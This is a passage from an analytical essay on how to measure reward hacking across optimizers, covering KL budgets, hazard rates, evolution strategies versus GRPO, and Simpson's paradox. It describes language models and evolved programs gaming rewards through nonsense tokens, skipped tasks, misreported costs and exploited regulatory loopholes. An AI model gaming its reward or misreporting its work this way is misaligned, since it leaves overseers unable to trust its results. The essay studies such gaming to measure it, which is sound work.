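They derived this from a simplified model, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fit very well for both best-of-n and a method that reweights answers directly.

According to this law, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons supports about 4.6 more nats. An optimizer at 8 nats might therefore still be making real progress against one proxy but mostly exploiting the errors of another. A rate per nat would mean little without the size of the proxy's training set.

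Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that select among finished answers. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which the true reward starts to fall. They prove that, as selection becomes stronger, the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

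As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 60th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and many of the answers between those ranges are exploits. A single random answer is good 10.1 percent of the time, the best of 2 is good 13.2 percent of the time, the best of 16 only 1.9 percent, and the best of 1,000 about 63 percent, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the curve has at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction no more than once as the proxy score increases. A researcher who doesn't know whether this condition holds can't infer from one downturn that more selection will only lower the true reward.

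### A single rate needs a constant hazard

The hazard of gaming is the chance that it starts in the next unit of pressure, given that it hasn't started yet. If T is the unit in which gaming starts, the hazard in unit t is

$$h_t = P(T = t \mid T \geq t).$$

If the hazard has the same value h in every unit, the chance that a run is still free of gaming after x units is $(1-h)^x$. The single number h then describes the whole process, and researchers can estimate it by dividing the number of times gaming started by the number of units in which it could still have started.

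In the boat example, the 194 clean runs contribute 10,000 episodes each, and the six gamed runs contribute the 5,000 before the circling began. That makes 1.97 million episodes and a hazard of about 3 per million. But all six cases came from CoastRunners, and the 19 other games had none. For CoastRunners alone, gaming began six times in 70,000 episodes, or 86 per million, each time at the halfway point. If the hazard had been 86 per million throughout, the chance of all ten runs staying clean up to that point would have been 1.4 percent. The CoastRunners average therefore doesn't describe the hazard in the first half of training or at the point when the circling began.

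A hazard that is constant in one unit will change in another, unless the two units are proportional. For example, if a random search has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit in each evaluation, the hazard per evaluation is constant. But each additional bit of selection doubles the total number of evaluations required, so the chance of finding the exploit during the next bit keeps growing.

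| Evaluations so far | Bits so far | Chance of finding the exploit during the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 32,768 | 15 | 3.2 percent |
| 524,288 | 19 | 41 percent |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 65 percent |

For the same search, a researcher would be right to say that the risk is steady when counting evaluations and that it rises sharply after about 15 bits when counting bits.

The hazard per step doesn't seem to be constant in real training runs. If it were, the median onsets of two groups of five runs would differ by more than 60 percent on average, but Deng and colleagues found a difference of only 24 percent. The recipe that probably had no onsets lowers their figure, but by far too little to explain the gap. The likely reason is their 50 percent threshold. An exploit takes time to spread to that share, so the hazard starts near zero and then rises.

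It also depends on what the model is training on. Hacking began earlier when the problems were ordered from easy to hard than it did with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with the exploits the model has found. If that is right, the hazard at step 200 depends partly on which problems the model sees at that step.

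Different models can have very different hazards in the same environment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a hackable reward during reinforcement learning on number puzzles. After fine-tuning on data that included some hacks, two of the Qwen models went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80 to 90 percent, with the change coming within about 100 steps. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. An average hazard over these models would be far too low for these two Qwen models and too high for Llama.

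The kind of exploit matters too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six biases in the scoring and found that onset times varied substantially between them. It defines onset as requiring both a growing gap between the biased score and a clean one and visible use of the shortcut. Because any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the onset step that came up most often. This makes the onset step less dependent on any one pair of thresholds, but a hazard calculated from it would still depend on the paper's definition of onset.

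For large reasoning models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left open whether the rate climbs suddenly at certain points in training or grows smoothly.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine hand-built proxies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on its network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. They mostly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In four of the five cases of reward hacking, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew.

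In one traffic simulation, an agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learn to stop their cars on the slip road. This raises the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway don't have to slow down, but the stopped cars never finish their journeys. An estimate based only on the small networks would have put the rate of this behaviour at zero.

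These jumps appear between models of different sizes, so they don't show that gaming starts suddenly during a single training run. With only a handful of sizes per environment, a fairly steep but smooth change could also look like a jump. The jumps are better evidence against extrapolating a rate from small networks to large ones than against a constant hazard per training step.

The different kinds of optimization power also give inconsistent measures of pressure. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Someone who measured pressure by proxy score, which made Gao and colleagues' two methods look alike, would see more harm with no increase in pressure.

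An average reward curve can also hide gaming completely. In the Atari game, a plane flies over a river, and one proxy rewarded it for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points, so Pan and colleagues list this proxy as causing no misalignment. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

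### Enormous rewards at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the most direct argument against a rate per nat. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not *very* rare, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, so that only the error is extreme, such a policy needn't be any better than the starting model.

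A policy can raise its average score by very occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring output. Suppose an answer scores above a high threshold $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the optimized policy raises that probability to $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 points to the average, because a score of at least $t$ with probability $10/t$ contributes at least $t \times 10/t = 10$.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | KL divergence |
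|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

The second policy gains as much as the first with about a seventieth of the KL. Both use far less than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16 sampling. So in principle, extreme gaming is possible with an arbitrarily small KL.

The same policy is extremely close to the starting model when measured in nats but extremely far from it when measured in evaluations. An optimizer that sampled answers from the starting model would need about a trillion of them to see one of the outputs in the bottom row.

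Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but don't show that training finds them, and they think KL and reward would more likely grow together during ordinary training. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Samples from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring nonsense. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, slightly more than picking the best of a million answers, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

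A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a set number of points for passing the tests, can't produce the effect. Game scores could more plausibly produce it, since the bug in Q\*bert gave nearly a million points when other networks scored in the thousands.

### What a curve can show

A curve plots the share of runs that have become gamed, or the share of episodes with gaming, against the optimization pressure applied so far. It shows when gaming starts, how fast it spreads, and whether it levels off or declines.

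In an invented example, training recipe A has a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step. Under recipe B, the hazard is zero for the first 1,000 steps and 5 in 1,000 per step after that.

| Length of run | Gamed runs under A | Gamed runs under B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 39 percent | 0 percent |
| 1,100 steps | 67 percent | 39 percent |
| 2,000 steps | 86 percent | 99 percent |

The curves cross at 1,250 steps, so a developer should choose B for a shorter run and A for a longer one. Ranking A and B by a single rate per step would give the wrong choice for either short or long runs.

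A curve also lets a developer choose a stopping point. Deng and colleagues trained their simulator to predict the whole distribution of onset steps for a recipe, and they report how well it predicts the 20th percentile, the step by which hacking dominates a fifth of the runs. A developer willing to accept a one-in-five risk could stop there. The average onset would be a poor guide because hacking would already dominate many runs by then.

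For a single optimizer, plotting gaming against pressure makes the choice of pressure measure matter less, though it doesn't settle which one to use. If KL always rises with the number of steps, switching between them stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others, but a peak of 40 percent gaming stays at 40 percent and the points stay in the same order. The slope does change, so a rate per unit of pressure, which is a slope, depends on the measure chosen.

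Every curve ends at the highest pressure tested. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, which shows that some curves continue smoothly well beyond the fitted data. Others don't, as the motorway agents showed. A developer with a flat curve up to 1,000 steps therefore has good evidence about a run of 1,000 steps and much weaker evidence about one of 5,000.

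## How does the choice of unit change which paradigm looks most prone to gaming?

The ranking of different kinds of optimizer by how much they game depends on the unit, even when the measurement is careful. In the invented example below, one laboratory evolves controllers for simulated robots, another trains game-playing agents by classical reinforcement learning (RL), and a third trains a language model by RL. All three have complete logs and use the same definition of gaming.

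| Invented counts | Evolution | Classical RL | Language-model RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per run | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Gamed runs | 80 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 2 |
| Gamed environments | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Gamed reward specifications | 12 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Gamed episodes | 240,000 of 4 million | 1.2 million of 10 million | 200,000 of 10 million |

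Dividing each count by its total gives four rates. Dividing the number of gamed runs by the amount of search, measured in evaluations or in bits, gives two more. A run of n episodes counts as $\log_2 n$ bits, as in best-of-n sampling.

| Invented rates | Evolution | Classical RL | Language-model RL | Looks most prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 20 percent | 30 percent | 100 percent | Language-model RL |
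| Per environment | 60 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | Evolution |
| Per reward specification | 30 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | Classical RL |
| Per episode | 6 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent | Classical RL |
| Gamed runs per million evaluations | 20 | 3 | 0.2 | Evolution |
| Gamed runs per 100 bits | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | Language-model RL |

Each paradigm looks most prone to gaming under two of the six rates. Evolution and language-model RL each look least prone under three, so an advocate of either could cite a favorable rate without misreporting anything.

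### Where the reversals come from

Language-model RL has the highest rate per run and the lowest per episode. If a paradigm's runs are all equally long and all its gaming happens in runs that count as gamed, then

$$\text{rate per episode} = \text{rate per run} \times \text{share of episodes gamed within those runs}.$$

The rate per episode is the share of runs that are gamed times the share of episodes gamed within those runs. This is 20 percent times 30 percent for evolution, 30 percent times 40 percent for classical RL, and 100 percent times 2 percent for language-model RL. Both language-model runs count as gamed, even though 98 percent of their episodes are clean, because the threshold is low. If the gaming were spread evenly over training, neither run would count at a threshold of 10 percent, and language-model RL would go from the highest rate per run to the lowest.

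Counting gamed runs per million evaluations makes paradigms with long runs look better, because a run can count as gamed only once. Both of the language-model laboratory's runs were gamed, but they totalled 10 million episodes, so its rate is 0.2 per million, the highest it could be. Evolution would look worse than language-model RL even if only one of its 400 runs were gamed, because its rate would be 0.25 per million.

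Dividing by bits leaves the paradigms in the same order as the rate per run. A language-model run is 500 times as long as an evolutionary run but has only 1.7 times as many bits (22.3 compared with 13.3), so dividing by bits adjusts only slightly for the extra search.

The rates per environment differ partly because the laboratories ran 400,000 episodes in each evolutionary environment and 500,000 in each classical RL environment, but only 10,000 in each language-model environment. If every environment within a paradigm had the same chance per episode of yielding an exploit, the discovery formula gives a chance of 2.3 per million for evolution, 1.4 for classical RL and 10.5 for language-model RL. Under this assumption, the language-model environments would be the easiest to game, even though they have by far the lowest gaming rate in the table. The assumption is crude, since real environments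 differ and a language model may carry an exploit from one coding problem to the next.

The rates per reward specification are fragile for a different reason. The language models had only five specifications, so one more gamed specification would raise their rate to 60 percent, the highest of the three paradigms, and one fewer would lower it to 20 percent, the lowest. Evolution's rate depends on what counts as a separate specification. The laboratory wrote four fitness functions for each environment, and evolution gamed 12 of these functions across six environments. If the laboratory counted each environment's four functions as one specification, evolution would have gamed 6 of 10 specifications, the highest rate of the three.

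### One language model, two ways of training it

The invented laboratories work on different tasks, and so do most real ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025, presented at ICML 2026) by training the same language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and with an evolution strategy.

The reward in their gaming comparison depended only on length. If y is the model's answer and s the shortest correct answer,

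$$R = -\left|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\right|.$$

Training used only two questions. The first asked for the sum 3 + 5, and the second asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The target answers were "8" and "No", so any single character earned full marks on the first question, and any two characters earned full marks on the second.

In each iteration, GRPO sampled 30 answers per question from one model. The evolution strategy took one answer per question from each of 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights. Both methods trained for 1,000 iterations, with four runs per setting, so they had equal numbers of runs and answers. Only GRPO used a KL penalty, and only in some settings.

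| Setting | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Gaming observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols. Qiu and colleagues saw no such answers from the evolution strategy, although its reward was slightly higher. With the smaller changes, its KL divergence was less than a third of that of GRPO without a penalty.

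It isn't clear which runs the GRPO averages include. According to the caption of the paper's table, an asterisk marks settings where the researchers observed reward hacking, but the results include only models that did not hack the reward. Both statements can be true if only some runs in a marked setting gamed the reward and the averages come from the others. But the text describes the figures as means and standard deviations across four runs. If the researchers excluded gamed runs, at least two clean runs must have remained in each marked setting, because a single run has no standard deviation, so one or two of the four would have gamed the reward. If they excluded none, anywhere from one to four could have. The conference poster by Qiu and colleagues includes the asterisk but not the sentence about exclusions, so it doesn't resolve the question.

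KL divergence doesn't separate settings with observed gaming from those without. Both GRPO settings without observed gaming moved further from the starting model, on average, than GRPO with no penalty. This may be chance, since the KL values varied widely between runs, or it may result from leaving gamed runs out of the averages.

The rewards also leave a lot of room for further optimization. Qiu and colleagues rescaled them so that an answer of the target length scores 1 and an answer 2,000 characters off scores 0. The evolution strategy's average reward of 0.889 means that its answers missed the target by about 220 characters on average, though a few very long answers could account for much of that. The test questions have answers such as "Paris" and "84", so a model that always wrote one meaningless symbol would score above 0.99. The experiment doesn't show whether the evolution strategy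 would still avoid gaming if it got that close to the maximum.

### What does zero gamed runs prove?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" in its abstract. In the body, Qiu and colleagues say that evolution strategies *inherently* avoid several limitations of RL, including its tendency to hack rewards. That is a much broader claim than a finding of no reward hacking on one task.

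If each run games with probability p, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make n independent clean runs only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For four clean runs, the bound is 53 percent. A method that gamed in half of its runs would still produce four clean ones about 6 percent of the time. If both evolution-strategy settings in the table have the same gaming rate, their runs can be pooled as zero gamed runs out of eight, and the bound falls to 31 percent. Qiu and colleagues also tried a third setting, and if its four runs were clean and it had the same rate too, the bound would be 22 percent. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the bound below 5 percent. For more than about 20 clean runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

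The bound also depends on the unit. Qiu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of eight test questions from each finished model, or 640 answers across the four runs of one setting. If all 640 were clean, the same four runs would give these bounds.

| Unit | Clean units | Upper bound on the gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test answer | 640 of 640 | 0.5 percent |
| Training run | 4 of 4 | 53 percent |
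| Reward specification | 1 of 1 | 95 percent |

The bound per answer is too low, because 160 answers from one model are far from independent. Even a correct bound would apply only to these four models. A claim about evolution strategies in general has to cover other rewards, but the experiment tested only one.

The choice of settings affects GRPO's rate too. Qiu and colleagues tried 11 penalty strengths and kept only the settings with a mean reward above 0.85, which left the four in the table. Suppose two runs gamed in each marked setting and none gamed elsewhere. The last column below gives the chance that all four runs that gamed would be GRPO runs if the training method made no difference.

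| GRPO settings included | Gamed GRPO runs | Gamed evolution-strategy runs | Chance of this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two with gaming | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3.8 percent |
| All four in the table | 4 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 17 percent |
| All 11 penalties | 4 of 44 | 0 of 12 | 37 percent |

The 3.8 percent overstates the evidence because it uses only the GRPO settings where gaming was already known to occur. The 37 percent probably understates it, since many of the strongly penalized runs can hardly have optimized the reward. With only four settings in the table, the result is a good reason to test evolution strategies further, but weak evidence that they inherently resist gaming.

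### Later comparisons

Two follow-up papers compared the accuracy and forgetting of evolution strategies and GRPO, but neither measured gaming. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' implementation to train two smaller models on four mathematical tasks. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points, and the evolution strategy did more damage to the models' existing abilities.

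Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a different Qwen model on four tasks in turn. After training on number puzzles, the evolution strategy had a lower KL divergence on those puzzles than GRPO (0.21 compared with 0.38), which agrees with the earlier result. But the next stage, training on mathematics, changed the evolution strategy model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. The low KL that Qiu and colleagues found may therefore not hold outside the task a model is training on, and it can't replace a direct test of gaming.

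*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies gaming more directly. The researchers rebuilt 32 real regulations in a simulator, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. A language model then proposed strategies for an actor subject to each regulation, and the simulator scored the outcome. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. The researchers gave each search method the same number of attempts and measured the share of known loopholes it found, averaged over the simulated environments.

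| Search method | Found by its first strategy | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 percent | 61.25 percent |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44 percent | 53.44 percent |
| Best-of-n sampling | 33.75 percent | 53.75 percent |

RL and evolution are almost level on the first strategy, but RL is well ahead by the end. Evolution starts about 10 points ahead of best-of-n and finishes 0.3 points behind. So even with the same environments and budget, the comparison between paradigms depends on whether researchers count early discoveries or all discoveries.

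The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the RL prompt included a growing list of loopholes the model had already used and could no longer exploit, whereas best-of-n got no such feedback. The list alone can't explain RL's lead, since a method that received the list but involved no training found only 42.81 percent. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' method, the evolutionary method used a language model to combine and rewrite text and didn't change the model's weights, so its results provide little evidence about evolution strategies that do.

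### Evolutionary systems that do game

Evolution as a whole is not immune to gaming, as Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes show. Evolution strategies specifically are not immune either, since one of them found the scoring bug in Q\*bert. Qiu and colleagues expect their method to resist gaming because it favours weights whose neighbours also score well, which should make it less likely to settle on an isolated exploit. That may help against some exploits, but the Q\*bert result rules out a general guarantee for evolution strategies.

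The Atari experiments also show that the reward can differ between paradigms within the same game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on raw scores, whereas researchers who use RL sometimes clip each reward, typically to between −1 and 1, so that a valuable target earns no more than an ordinary one. The evolution strategy's best Space Invaders agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that chasing large rewards sometimes came at the expense of a game's main objective. That agent and an RL agent trained on clipped rewards would differ in specification as well as optimizer.

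Newer evolutionary systems use a language model to rewrite programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern in experiments with one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. One user described a program that created a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. A language model that checked each experiment's setup caught many common exploits in advance, but others still appeared during the search. The description "frequent" comes from people who have used the system a lot, and it has no denominator.

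*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) gives some denominators for systems of this kind. It examines 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. On a task that asks for a schedule of 300 transactions, the top program scored about five times as much as the best independently written programs by scheduling only 3 of them.

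The choice of unit makes a large difference here too. Three of the five scorers (60 percent) accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The researchers checked the winning programs of 593 runs and found that 29 (5 percent) either skipped most of the task or misreported their own costs. In the worst run on the transaction task, over a third of all candidate programs had the exploit's score. On PRISM, a task about distributing requests between language-model servers, 22 of 120 winners (18 percent) served almost none of the requests. But if the researchers had kept the highest-scoring program from each method's 40 runs without checking it, they would have chosen one of these 22 for all three methods.

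The transaction exploit also seems to depend on which language model writes the programs. GPT-5 mini produced 3 exploiting winners out of 120, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced none out of 118. If Gemini's true rate were also 2.5 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of producing none, so the difference may be real, but the evidence is weak.

Counting programs also hides a large difference in token use. Evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per program, because each prompt contained earlier programs for the model to improve. Independent sampling used 4,100 to 6,000 per program. Oved and colleagues found an average ratio of 5.7. If one program in a thousand were a case of gaming under each method, the two would look equally prone per program, but independent sampling would have nearly six times as many cases per token.

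## Why does no unit carry over from one optimizer to another?

A case of gaming gets into the records only after four things have happened. The environment or the reward specification contains an exploit, the optimizer discovers it, the optimizer amplifies it, and somebody notices. For a training run, the recorded rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{discovered} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{amplified} \mid \text{discovered}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{amplified}).$$

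Two invented laboratories can arrive at the same rate in very different ways.

| | Exists | Discovered | Amplified | Noticed | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose specifications, short runs | 80 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Tight specifications, long runs | 10 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |

If the laboratories swapped optimizers and run lengths, and the factors stayed the same, the laboratory with loose specifications would record 40 percent and the other about 0.6 percent. Each laboratory's original 5 percent figure therefore depends on its specifications and run length as well as its optimizer.

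Only the discovery and amplification of an exploit depend mainly on how the optimizer searches. Whether the exploit exists depends mostly on the designers, although finer control over a car's acceleration also opened up new exploits in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Noticing an exploit depends on people, as with the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected.

### One rare exploit in four optimizers

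Suppose a simulated robot is meant to walk and earns about 100 points for walking well. A bug in the simulator throws the robot across the map if it kicks in a certain way, which earns 1,000 points. Suppose also that every optimizer has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the kick in each evaluation. Every optimizer then takes a million evaluations on average to find it for the first time, but the consequences of finding it differ greatly from one optimizer to another.

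In a genetic algorithm with elitism, the best candidate passes into the next generation unchanged. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) trained game-playing networks this way. If the simulator is deterministic, the robot that found the kick scores 1,000 again in every later generation. One discovery is then enough for the final champion to have the exploit, unless another candidate finds something that scores higher.

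The exploit's share of the population depends on how often the kick survives mutation. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a different paper from the anecdote collection, used a genetic algorithm with 12,501 candidates and bred from the top 5 percent, which gives each parent about 20 offspring. If half of the offspring keep the kick, the number of exploiting robots grows from 1 to about 11, 111 and 1,111 in three generations. After that, every parent has the exploit and about half of each new generation uses it. If only 1 percent of the offspring keep the kick, an average generation contains 1.25 exploiting robots, or 0.01 percent of the population, even though the champion uses the exploit in both cases.

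Randomness in the environment makes elitism less reliable. Such and colleagues therefore tested the top 10 candidates of each generation on 30 more episodes and kept the one with the best average. A robot whose kick works once in 100 attempts would fail all 30 retests about 74 percent of the time, and would then look like an ordinary walker.

An evolution strategy of the kind that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used has one central set of weights, θ. As in the Q\*bert study, the algorithm tests copies with random changes to the weights. It maximizes their average score,

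$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right],$$

where f is the score, ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose that around some centre a share w of the copies have the kick and score 1,000, while the others score b. This centre beats ordinary walking if

$$1{,}000\,w + b\,(1-w) > 100.$$

If the copies without the kick fall over and score nothing, w has to be above 10 percent. If they still walk and score 100, any w above zero is enough. If they fall over but the kick is worth a million points instead of 1,000, w only has to be above 0.01 percent. Averaging therefore protects against narrow exploits with modest rewards, but may not when the rewards are huge.

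The size of the random changes, σ, strongly affects where an evolution strategy ends up. Lehman and colleagues built simple landscapes with two adjustable numbers and a score for every point. One had a row of small peaks on the way to the highest ground. With σ at 0.16, the strategy passed over the small peaks, and with σ at 0.002 it stopped at the first. Another landscape was a ring around a hole where the score is zero. With σ at 0.16, the strategy's centre ended up in the middle of the hole, because most of the copies landed on the ring. If the ring were an exploit, most copies would game but the centre wouldn't, so a researcher who tested only the centre would record no gaming.

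Versions of the algorithm also differ in how much one copy's discovery affects an update. Salimans and colleagues used only the copies' ranks, as in the Q\*bert study. With 10,000 copies and evenly spaced ranks centred on zero, the best copy gets 0.02 percent of the total weight in an update. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies and, instead of ranking them, rescaled each iteration's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this method, if one copy found an exploit and scored 1,000 while the other 29 scored 100, it would get half of the total weight.

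A policy-gradient method adds randomness to the actions, whereas an evolution strategy adds it to the weights. The policy-gradient method then makes each sampled action more likely if the episode scored better than expected. Suppose the robot's exploit, a kick, starts with odds of one in a million per episode, and each appearance doubles those odds while nothing else changes them. After the first appearance, the second takes another 500,000 episodes on average, the third another 250,000, and so on. The 19 appearances after the first therefore take about a million episodes in total, and by then the robot kicks in about half of its episodes. But if practice at ordinary walking halves the odds between one appearance and the next, the kick stays at one in a million.

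Best-of-n sampling never changes the policy. With n = 16, an attempt that includes the kick wins its group of 16, but the next 16 attempts are no more likely to include it. Selection raises the exploit's share from 1 in a million attempts to 16 in a million winners, and sampling more groups doesn't raise it further.

| Optimizer | Immediate effect of one discovery | After another million evaluations |
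|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with elitism | The best candidate has the exploit | The champion games, as do between 0.01 and 50 percent of candidates |
| Evolution strategy with 10,000 ranked copies | 0.02 percent of the weight in one update | Depends on how many nearby copies also have the kick |
| Policy gradient | The odds double | About half of episodes are gamed |
| Best-of-16 | One gamed winner | Still 16 gamed winners per million |

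### Discovery differs too

The equal chance of discovery was a generous assumption. Suppose another exploit requires the robot to lean backwards at each of 100 steps. A policy that leans backwards half of the time, choosing independently at each step, would do this in about one episode in $10^{30}$. A random change to the weights can make a robot lean backwards all the time, perhaps in one copy out of 1,000. Salimans and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of difference. Their evolution strategy taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways and backwards, gaits they never saw with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The gaits weren't necessarily gaming, but an exploit that depended on one of them would be much easier to find with the evolution strategy.

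A policy gradient is more likely to find an exploit that takes a single odd action. Qiu and colleagues argue that randomness at every step promotes reward hacking in language models because one sampled token may be enough to trigger it. Their evolution strategy doesn't sample tokens during training. Each altered copy of the model always writes its most probable token, so a nonsensical symbol with a probability of one in a million can't appear unless a change to the weights makes it the top choice. This may explain why they saw no gaming from the evolution strategy. If so, the strategy didn't discover the exploits, which is a separate effect from any tendency to avoid isolated ones.

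The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and Qiu and colleagues accept that their account of how the methods differ still needs direct evidence. They also cite Lehman and colleagues' paper as showing that evolution strategies are inherently less susceptible to reward hacking, but that paper measured how robust controllers are to random changes. It took ten humanoid controllers from each of three methods, all scoring about 6,000 points, and tested 1,000 randomly altered versions of each. The evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more of their score than those from TRPO or the genetic algorithm. This robustness makes it plausible that an evolution strategy would miss narrow exploits, but not wide ones, which are also robust.

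### When would a unit transfer?

For a unit to transfer between two optimizers, equal amounts of it must give equal chances of gaming under both. Let $G_A(u,x)$ be the chance that optimizer A has gamed specification x after u units, and define $G_B$ in the same way for optimizer B. The condition is

$$G_A(u,x) = G_B(u,x)$$

for every amount u and every specification x in the comparison. Approximate equality would do for most purposes. So would a fixed exchange rate c, with $G_A(u,x) = G_B(cu,x)$, in the way that miles convert to kilometres.

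The examples above rule out a fixed conversion rate between optimizers, because a rate measured on one exploit can be wrong by many orders of magnitude for the next. One episode of policy-gradient training may be worth a great many evaluations of an evolution strategy when the exploit needs a single odd token, but it is worth almost nothing when the exploit requires leaning backwards 100 times in a row.

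Even in ordinary learning, optimizers need very different numbers of evaluations to reach the same score. To reach about 6,000 points on the humanoid task, Lehman and colleagues' evolution strategy used 1 million episodes and their genetic algorithm used 62,505,000. TRPO used 21,504,000 time steps. Lehman and colleagues call a direct comparison difficult because steps aren't episodes, but at 1,000 steps per episode, TRPO would have needed only about 21,500 episodes. If each method were run once and discovered the same exploit just as it reached 6,000 points, the number of discoveries per million episodes would be 0.016 for the genetic algorithm, 1 for the evolution strategy and about 47 for TRPO, although each method gamed the task in its only run.

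Comparing optimizers at equal reward doesn't ensure that they have searched the same places. All three methods in that experiment had about the same reward, but their controllers responded very differently to small changes in the weights. KL divergence doesn't solve this either, because it grows at different speeds in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Lower in both groups, higher overall

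Even if a unit did carry over between optimizers, it wouldn't be safe to pool results from different specifications. For example, researchers might run two optimizers 100 times each, with some runs on loose specifications that have obvious gaps and others on tight ones.

| | Loose specifications | Tight specifications | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 45 of 90 (50 percent) | 0 of 10 (0 percent) | 45 of 100 (45 percent) |
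| Optimizer B | 6 of 10 (60 percent) | 9 of 90 (10 percent) | 15 of 100 (15 percent) |

A games less often than B on both loose and tight specifications, but its overall rate is three times as high. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because 90 percent of A's runs used loose specifications, compared with 10 percent of B's. B would have gamed 55 percent of its runs with A's mix of specifications, and A would have gamed 5 percent with B's mix. A has the lower rate whenever both optimizers have the same mix.

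Something similar could easily happen between paradigms. If researchers in evolutionary computation mostly write a new fitness function for each experiment, and researchers in classical reinforcement learning mostly reuse benchmarks that others have already debugged, a pooled comparison would partly measure how old the specifications are.

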